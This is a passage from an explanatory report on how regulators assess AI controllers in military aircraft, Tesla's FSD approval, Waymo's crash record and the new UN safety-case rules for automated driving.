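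DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a second kind of test aircraft, a standard F-16 modified under the VENOM programme. The modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and AI control. The Air Force has several of these aircraft, so it can run more trials and eventually fly agents together. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the 2023 dogfights and later managed the DARPA programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and whether it can be trusted.

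All these flights had permission for trials only. Pilots will also stay aboard the X-62A for its next round of research, for which the Air Force has received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

### Aircraft with nobody on board

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. They have no safety pilot to take over. Their software has two parts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy, or the "AI pilot", takes broad directions from a human operator, chooses manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software.

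This division could allow the same approach to approval as on the X-62A, provided that the flight software reliably rejects dangerous commands.

On 6 April 2026 one of the prototypes, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after takeoff and was destroyed, without injuring anyone. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was therefore in the layer that would have to protect the aircraft from an AI pilot's errors. A monitor that relied on the same wrong figures would also be wrong about which manoeuvres were safe.

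The company corrected the software and resumed flights on 20 May. It said that "technical authorities endorsed the software changes". That phrase, which Defense One (2026) also quotes, does not identify the authorities or the evidence that persuaded them.

A month later the Air Force awarded production contracts for this aircraft and for Anduril's FQ-44. D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* that the service considered both ready for full-scale manufacturing. The service is buying the mission software separately so that updates are easy. The production contracts do not authorise a learned controller to fly either aircraft in combat, and no published account explains how the Air Force will clear the mission software or its updates, or how much of the software consists of trained models. In September the aircraft were still awaiting tests in the Emerald Flag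 exercise, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

### Reviews of autonomous weapons

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's policy directive on autonomy in weapons, applies from design and testing through use. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Besides rigorous verification and realistic testing (section 1), the directive requires weapons to be robust enough to limit the chance and consequences of failure. A weapon that cannot keep to the constraints its commander and operator intended must break off the attack or get operator input before continuing. The directive sets no numerical limit on failures like civil aviation's one in a billion hours.

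The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that changes to a weapon's operating state, including changes from machine learning, require new testing. This requirement is hard to reconcile with overnight software updates. On the X-62A, the safety trips and the pilot contained the effects of an untested change, but no comparable protection limits the harm if an autonomous weapon chooses the wrong target. The Pentagon has not said publicly how much retesting an update to a combat drone's mission software would need.

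Unless the directive exempts them, autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

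Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to need review, or the definition let too many weapons avoid it. A drone whose software does all the flying may fall outside the definition if a person selects each target.

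The January 2023 revision added a working group to help with the review process and a flowchart showing which weapons need review. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought it was meant to encourage project managers to go ahead, since they now had a procedure to follow.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article also describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company, which refused contract changes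 that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which unlike a civil regulator has a stake in whether a supplier lifts its restrictions, took coercive measures against the company in February and March.

British policy addresses defence AI in general rather than weapons specifically. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It turns the ministry's five ethical principles, which include human responsibility and reliability, into instructions for anyone who develops, buys or uses AI in defence. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for applying them. Projects must assess their ethical risks early and gather evidence throughout a system's life, with more scrutiny where the risks are greater. JSP 936 adds to existing approvals, so an aircraft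 with a learned controller must still satisfy the Military Aviation Authority, and a new weapon still needs a legal review under the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol.

### The case for accepting more risk

Frank Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force during the X-62A dogfights and flew in the aircraft in May 2024, based his case for autonomy on reaction time. He said that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, that software needs far less, and that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose." On this view, a slow approval process also causes casualties, because crews go to war with worse equipment while the evidence accumulates.

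Crashing an uncrewed prototype in a desert costs money but kills no one. After a YFQ-42A crashed in April, Colonel Timothy Helfrich defended the programme's decision to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", as Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reports. The crash partly supports him, since it exposed a serious autopilot fault at a company airfield rather than in combat. Aviation Today (2026) objected that when a programme has only a few expensive prototypes, one crash can halt the rapid testing that is supposed to justify the risk. The April crash stopped YFQ-42A flights for six weeks.

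Kendall's argument also makes the trials harder to rely on. If people are too slow to intervene in combat, the safety pilot who made the trials acceptable will be of little use there. The X-62A flights tested an agent together with safety trips and a pilot. Judging the agent alone would require knowing how often the safety trips and the pilot had to intervene.

Kohler states that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. That is good news, but it does not cover the automatic trips, and the published accounts give no count of those. Suppose that neither the pilots nor the trips had intervened on any of the 21 flights. If each flight had the same chance *p* of needing a rescue, the highest value consistent with that record at 95 per cent confidence would solve:

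(1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 0.13, so the agent might still need rescuing on about one flight in eight. Even that figure assumes the flights were repeated tests of one agent, but several companies supplied agents and engineers kept changing them.

The Air Force and DARPA have also withheld how often the agents won, with good reason, because an enemy could study a record of their defeats for weaknesses. Counts of safety trips would probably reveal less and be more useful for judging safety, but outsiders don't have those either. They can tell that the Air Force found the trials safe enough to continue, but they can't tell how well the agents flew.

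More flights of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty without making the opponents more realistic. The human pilots in the 2023 dogfights were colleagues following an agreed build-up of manoeuvres. An enemy would search for situations that make the agent fail, and would have good reason to keep any it found secret until it could exploit them in combat.

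## Road tests and driving data

The X-62A's 21 flights were too few to show how often its agents needed intervention. Cars can provide much better statistics because a fleet of thousands can drive millions of kilometres in a few weeks. When the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for ordinary customers in April 2026, the supporting evidence included such data.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and motorways while the driver supervises. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12, from early 2024, a single neural network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city driving. A conventional assessor would have traced that code to requirements. In autumn 2026 Tesla renamed the European version Tesla Assisted Driving.

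### An approval with two legal bases

The EU applies vehicle regulations that countries agree at the United Nations, and two of them cover cars that steer themselves. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, lets drivers look away on motorways until the car signals them to take over. The system must avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver would have avoided, whether a neural network or handwritten code controls the car. If another car cuts in, for example, the regulation's model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The UN's 2026 rules on driverless systems (section 7) go beyond motorways.

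UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that the driver must supervise at all times. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that Tesla had to meet more than 400 requirements under it. The manufacturer must use visual, audible and tactile warnings to discourage drivers from relying on the system too much. According to the car news site Electrek, it must also report safety-critical incidents and send the authority performance data at least once a year.

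According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, FSD did not fit entirely within Regulation 171. The RDW therefore also used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that this article lets a member state approve technology that the common rules do not yet cover if the manufacturer shows an equivalent level of safety. Ford had used the same article for hands-off driving on motorways, and BMW also had an approval for such driving. Tesla's approval extends hands-off driving to city streets.

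Other member states may recognise a provisional approval of this kind while they wait for the EU-wide vote. Jakobi reports that twelve had done so by early December 2026.

### What the RDW tested

The RDW and Tesla started a joint test programme about 18 months before the decision. In November 2025 the RDW said it expected Tesla to demonstrate compliance in February, and the approval followed on 10 April.

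RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs that the authority carried out with its own equipment. Testing took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city streets and extreme weather. At an average of 50 km/h, that would be about 150,000 kilometres, too few to reliably reveal a fault that occurs once in a million kilometres. But testers can stage difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, ten times in a morning, when one might occur only once in many thousands of kilometres of normal driving. Staged tests reveal less about how the system handles situations that the testers didn't anticipate.

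The RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared test cars using FSD with the newest Teslas that lacked it. This comparison group is sensible because the cars have similar brakes and crash protection, whereas a comparison with older cars of other makes would have favoured Tesla. The comparison could still be misleading if the two groups had different drivers or used different roads. The RDW checked how Tesla collected the data, and its experts reviewed the company's statistical analysis. The RDW has not published the results, the outcomes it compared or how it allowed for differences between drivers.

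### The network or the watched driver

When the RDW announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it called the system "at least as safe" as the others. Both times it gave strict and continuous monitoring of the driver as the reason.

The RDW therefore approved the combination of a network and a human driver. In the terms of section 4, the driver is both the monitor and the recovery controller, and sensors in the cabin check that the driver is paying attention. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to grab it. If they look away for too long, the car warns them, and after repeated lapses it temporarily disables the system. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on.

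Accident rates from supervised cars are weak evidence of how well the network would drive alone. Suppose one network makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 kilometres and its driver misses one mistake in a thousand. Another makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 kilometres and its driver misses one in ten. Both would have one accident per million kilometres. To tell the two networks apart, somebody has to count how often drivers take over and judge what would have happened if they hadn't. Neither the RDW nor Tesla has published such a count for Europe.

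The two cases also call for different safeguards, because people tend to pay less attention as a system improves. Popa describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of American Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. One owner who sleeps while FSD drives said "the taboo has fallen away" as the system got better. Some owners fool the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, asked federal regulators in September whether the camera still works when a driver covers the lens.

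The RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, the American videos are weak evidence against the Dutch approval, and Tesla cannot use its billions of American kilometres to support it. The videos are still relevant to the narrower question of whether a photograph would also fool a European car. The RDW has not published any test of this.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

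By mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to the RDW. A record with no failures limits how high the failure rate can be, but does not show that the rate is zero.

Suppose that each kilometre carries the same small probability *p* of a failure, independently of the others. The probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As with the X-62A flights, the highest value of *p* consistent with that record at 95 per cent confidence solves:

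(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 24 million kilometres, *p* is at most 3 ÷ 24,000,000, or one relevant incident per 8 million kilometres. This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Somebody recorded every relevant incident. The RDW has not said what makes an incident relevant, and a near miss that the driver prevented may not count.
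- FSD was driving. The RDW gives the distance covered by cars that have the system, and its wording leaves open whether the system was on. If it was on for half the distance, the limit becomes one per 4 million kilometres.
- Future driving will be similar. The period ran from April to June, so it included no winter, and drivers could switch the system off wherever they distrusted it.
- The software stays the same. An update can introduce a fault into every car at once, so failures may also come in clusters.

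Even if all four hold, the limit applies to the network and driver together, and 24 million kilometres is a short distance for measuring the rarest and worst outcomes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same formula to deaths and calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres) without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers. At its average pace over those first 67 days, the Dutch fleet would take more than three years to drive that far, and Tesla would probably replace the software several times in that period.

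The RDW has dealt with part of this problem by collecting more data. For now, it requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can impose measures on the company if the figures look bad. The approval therefore depends partly on evidence collected after the RDW granted it.

### The crash evidence Tesla sent to other regulators

Tesla went further than the RDW and told European officials that FSD prevents fatal crashes. Reuters investigated this claim in *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026). It obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries, and asked seven traffic-safety researchers to assess the company's studies.

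One of these was an "evidence dashboard" that Tesla said it had shared with EU regulators in April. It compared cars using FSD, driven by Tesla's professional drivers, with all Teslas driven by ordinary owners in Europe. The FSD cars had covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, against hundreds of millions for the others. That was too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted other events, including honking, hard braking, sharp cornering and failure to use the indicators.

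The researchers considered hard braking a reasonable sign of danger, though they thought its link to crashes was uncertain, and they considered honking and indicator use poor signs. A trained driver who knows the system's weaknesses may also take over earlier than an owner would, so the comparison cannot separate the network's effect from the driver's. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) points out that, according to the study's fine print, its results are not "causal estimates". All seven researchers concluded that the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents deaths.

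Reuters had already reported in June that Tesla gave Dutch and Swedish regulators misleading safety figures. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted criticised the figures. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. The RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had done extensive investigations of its own (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

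This is a reasonable defence of the Dutch decision, because the RDW's tests do not depend on Tesla's publicity. It also makes those tests very important, because Reuters found that other countries were relying heavily on them to decide how to vote.

The emails described in Lambert (2026), *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, raise doubts about how strictly the RDW reviewed Tesla's FSD system. Lambert reports that Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of work. A week later, an RDW employee asked how the authority might "adjust or reduce the required effort". When Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, the RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely. The RDW told Reuters that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise its independence.

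A test watched by video can be as informative as one watched in person. An exchange about Tesla's software updates matters more for learned controllers, because a retrained network reaches the car through an update. When Tesla resisted a meeting about the updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

### The undisclosed file

Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because the safety file is confidential. Popa reports that Tesla asked for this confidentiality in 2024, and Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026) describes the request. The RDW replies that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval and that the RDW is as open as the law allows.

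The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels, objects to the process as a whole. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complained that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe based on one country's approval. Tesla has a fair interest in protecting its designs, but the RDW could publish its definition of a relevant incident, or the number of times drivers took over, without revealing how the network works.

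### The speed margin and the European vote

Sweden's main objection was to Speed Offset, a setting that let the driver have the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. Because this was a design feature, the objection did not depend on crash statistics. The Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee on 30 April that the committee should reject FSD unless Tesla removed this ability, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The agency argued that a machine that systematically breaks the speed limit undermines both the law and the safety benefits of automation.

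Danish and Estonian officials answered that the driver remains responsible. That determines who pays the fine, but it doesn't shorten the distance a car needs to stop from 150 km/h. The system also often misreads speed limits, a Belgian safety group found in September, and any margin then applies to the wrong limit.

On 3 November the RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The maximum speed margin fell from 50 to 10 per cent, and it now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must also hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h, and they get earlier warnings when their attention drifts, Jakobi reports. The RDW found that the changes would not adversely affect how the system works or how the car drives, so the original approval could stand without amendment, according to 凤凰网 (2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). The RDW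 had evidently considered the 50 per cent margin acceptable in April.

The changes helped Tesla win votes. Germany had promised its support if Tesla renamed the system and cut the margin to 10 per cent. France, which first opposed FSD and then decided to run its own tests, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla to monitor its cars on French roads more closely. None of this adds public evidence about how well the network drives.

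The committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it will lapse after six months. FSD's approval for service in about a dozen countries is therefore provisional.

### What American authorities require

American manufacturers certify their own cars (section 1), so they can sell a supervised system like FSD without showing any authority how well it drives. Such a system also doesn't need a California permit for automated vehicles, because the law treats the human as the driver.

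States impose more checks on a driverless taxi before it carries passengers. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment. The company must state where and in what conditions the cars will operate and certify that they can do so safely. The state's Public Utilities Commission gives permission to carry paying passengers.

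Most federal oversight comes after deployment. Under a standing order first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving driverless or supervised systems to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The public does not always learn much from these reports. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, but Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports.

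States can act faster by withdrawing a permit. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest published record for cars with nobody at the wheel. Its analysis covers more than 270 million such miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). These figures come much closer than Tesla's to measuring the controller itself, because no driver is there to correct its mistakes, although staff can still advise a car remotely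 when its software has trouble with a situation.

| | RDW's assessment of FSD | Tesla's dashboard | Waymo's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervised the driving | A driver in the car | Tesla's professional drivers | Nobody in the driver's seat |
| Distance with the system | 1.8 million km in Europe | Tens or hundreds of thousands of miles | More than 270 million miles |
| Compared with | New Teslas without FSD | All owner-driven Teslas in Europe | Human drivers in similar conditions |
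| Outcome | Not published | Honking, hard braking and similar events | Crashes with injuries |

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, explain the comparison method in an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and counted them regardless of fault. For human drivers, they divided the crashes in police records by the distance people drive in the same areas. They then gave more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most, since a busy city centre has more crashes per mile than a suburb.

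Police records leave out many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report almost all of its own. The researchers therefore raised the figure for human drivers, using a federal estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. If the 2026 analysis applied this correction in the same way, the reduction without it would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Random error is smaller. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over the whole distance. An 82 per cent reduction leaves about 194. Chance could easily move that number by 28 in either direction, which gives a reduction of between 79 and 85 per cent. Waymo therefore has enough data on injuries, and any serious error is more likely to come from the choice of human drivers for comparison.

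Critics object that the human drivers used for comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A careful, sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this objection by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers of recent models. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The human group still included bad drivers, and the research team came from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re.

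Death rates are harder to compare. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless cars have not covered enough distance to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. The 3 ÷ *n* rule supports his argument, because even with no deaths in 270 million miles, the true rate could be as high as one per 90 million miles, which is close to the American average for human drivers. Waymo's cars have in fact been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles. The Waymo was empty and did not cause that crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it.

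### California's freeway bar

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Fortune reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

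These incidents would not appear in an analysis of injury crashes, though they could easily have hurt construction workers, and California acted before any crash had happened. Poor performance in a rare situation can also have little effect on an average over 270 million miles. If closures make up one mile in 100,000, the whole record includes only 2,700 miles of them. Kusano and colleagues' comparison covered surface streets, so it is not evidence about freeways.

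Waymo could reply that human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, and that replacing its cars with human drivers would cause more injuries. The crash data offer some support for that argument on city streets. California restricted the cars only where the problem had appeared, which is consistent with the argument. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

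## Safety cases and audits of the manufacturer

Training records, proofs, monitors and road tests all leave gaps, so somebody has to judge whether together they are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer writes it, and an assessor looks for its weak points. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

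Car makers used to justify a driver assistance system largely by collecting the documents that the relevant standards require. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), this is no longer enough for automated driving, and developers also need a structured argument.

### One claim about a pedestrian detector

Suppose that a driverless shuttle carries visitors around a hospital site by day at up to 30 km/h, and a neural network finds pedestrians in its camera images. A small part of the safety case might look like this:

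| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector reports a pedestrian in the shuttle's path from at least 15 metres away, and fails to do so in no more than 1 encounter in 10,000 |
| Argument | The shuttle can stop within 13 metres, so 15 metres is early enough. The test encounters resemble those on the site, so the miss rate will be similar |
| Evidence | Brake tests, and 30,000 recorded encounters, kept out of training, in which the detector missed nobody |
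| Doubt | The detector may miss wheelchair users, who appear in only 300 of the recordings |

By the 3 ÷ *n* rule from section 6, 30,000 encounters without a miss put the miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, which is just enough for the claim. For the 300 wheelchair users, the same rule only puts the miss rate below 1 in 100, which is a poor result for a hospital and does not show in the overall average.

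Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could make a safety argument fail even though all its evidence is true. If the doubt is that a shuttle's recordings include too few wheelchair users, the developer could record many more, add a laser sensor that detects any object of that size, or keep the shuttle off some of the paths. Each of these changes needs its own claim and evidence.

Even a perfect detection at 15 metres comes too late on a wet road, where the shuttle brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead of 4 and needs 18 metres to stop. The test result would also be wrong if the people who labelled the recordings missed the same half-hidden pedestrians as the network. A complete safety case contains many fragments like this one, which engineers often draw as a tree whose top claim is that the whole vehicle is safe.

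### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems, both of which require a safety case. They are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). They cover systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. Their technical content is largely the same, but their legal effects differ, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

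| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals | Serves as a template, which each country may or may not write into its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type-approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
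| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but with effect only through national rules |

Regulation 185 is not yet an adopted rule in the sense used in section 1. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft and gave the countries in the 1958 Agreement six months to object. It will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had expected entry into force in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

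The EU already has its own binding rule for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which also covers safety management, simulation and reporting from vehicles in use.

Countries in the 1998 Agreement are acting at different speeds. China published a compulsory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. China's delegate had said earlier that the rule builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The United States has only asked for comments. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the treaty expects the country to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, and to explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

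### What the manufacturer has to show

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The older UN Regulation 157 gives its model driver exact reaction times (section 6), but the new rules set no single figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would let manufacturers choose how to apply the standard, for example by modelling a reference driver or by defining good behaviour. They would have to explain their choice, and no approach would count as better than another.

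The choice of which human driver to compare a system with can decide the result. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes the 1.15 seconds allowed in Regulation 157 travels 16 metres before braking, and one who takes 1.5 seconds travels 21 metres. A system that travels 18 metres before braking does better than the second driver but worse than the first, so an assessor has to examine the assumed driver as carefully as the car.

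The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks from design until the last vehicle is retired. Assessors audit these procedures. They might ask whether an engineer who finds a fault in the pedestrian detector can delay a release, and who can overrule that engineer. An audit can show that a company is organised to catch its mistakes, but it does not test the detector. Japan's delegate told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

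Testing has to combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, because no single method is sufficient (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). A simulator can run thousands of rare situations overnight, but the results are worthless if it doesn't behave like the real world, so manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. For the shuttle, engineers could stage the same crossing on a track and in the simulator, then compare when the detector responds and where the shuttle stops. The detector's response is harder to match than the braking, because a network may respond to details of computer-generated pedestrians that people don't notice, and so do better in the simulator than on the street.

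Assessors can run their own tests. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises lets them choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and run some in simulation. Under one proposal, if the system contributes to a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show that it has fixed the problem before approval.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious events to the authorities. The vehicles must also carry a data recorder. The effect of these requirements depends partly on guidance that is still a draft and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The European Commission has proposed wording under which a manufacturer would weigh the consequences of an event against the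 impact of a change before deciding what to fix (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This is reasonable because retraining a network to fix a trivial fault can introduce a worse one, but it also gives the manufacturer considerable discretion.

Regulators are already planning amendments. Proposals from October include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The first version omitted such a plan, which is a significant gap because one faulty update can affect every car at once (section 6).

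### Whether the rules look inside the controller

The UN rules, which Gardner calls technology-neutral, mainly cover how a system behaves and how its maker developed it. The published summaries of the rules and the draft guidance mention no requirement to show how a neural network reaches its outputs and no standard for training data. The guidance proposes judging test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and the rules of the road, all of which apply equally to handwritten code.

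An assessor can still ask about the network, because the manufacturer has to describe the system and its safety concept. The proposed requirement for a root-cause analysis could also force the manufacturer to examine the network more closely. But a company might meet that requirement by adding training images like those the detector got wrong, retraining the network and repeating the test, without learning what caused the errors.

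Delegates to the UN working party on automated vehicles had argued for years about how to regulate AI. A Russian expert proposed treating AI as ordinary software, and therefore as a design choice that needed no design requirements, and leaving any risks to the audit (session report, GlobalAutoRegs). In 2022 the French delegation objected that trust in AI depends on transparency and the ability to check that it works (*Views on Artificial Intelligence*, GlobalAutoRegs, 2022). A draft resolution discussed in 2023 recommended validating AI before deployment and certifying a function again if an update significantly changed it.

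The working party's separate paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes regulated systems as frozen models (section 1), with the manufacturer validating and assessing each retrained version before sending it to cars. This is the clearest statement about machine learning in the UN documents. It limits when a network may change but barely addresses what the network has learned.

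Technology neutrality is sensible, since failing to detect a pedestrian is just as dangerous whether the software was handwritten or learned. But it leaves the manufacturer to address the particular failures of learned components in its safety case, and the UN text gives little guidance on how to do so.

### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

Two voluntary standards offer some of that help. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address, along with common mistakes. An independent assessor checks the case against these lists. The standard's principal author was Philip Koopman, the critic of driverless-car statistics in section 6. It sets no pass mark for driving, but it calls for developers to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the product is in use, such as how often the shuttle detects a pedestrian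 late.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers data, training, testing and monitoring after release, much as EASA's learning assurance does for aircraft. It also calls for an argument that the AI component is safe enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

Neither appears to be compulsory anywhere. A manufacturer could follow both when it writes a safety case under the UN rules, and the authority could still reject the case.

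### Three claims about a runway network

Aviation has a similar approach, but only in research. The Overarching Properties are three claims about a finished product, and an applicant would argue for them directly instead of working through the objectives of DO-178C. The FAA and NASA are considering them as the basis for an alternative means of compliance. The FAA-sponsored study by Paul and colleagues, a team from GE, published in July 2026, applies them to the hypothetical runway-alignment system described in section 1:

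- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what the users want. For a network, the study extends this to the training data, which must suit the conditions the aircraft will meet.
- **Correctness:** the product meets its requirements in all foreseeable conditions. Engineers test the trained model, and then the version on the aircraft's computer, with data that the developers have not used.
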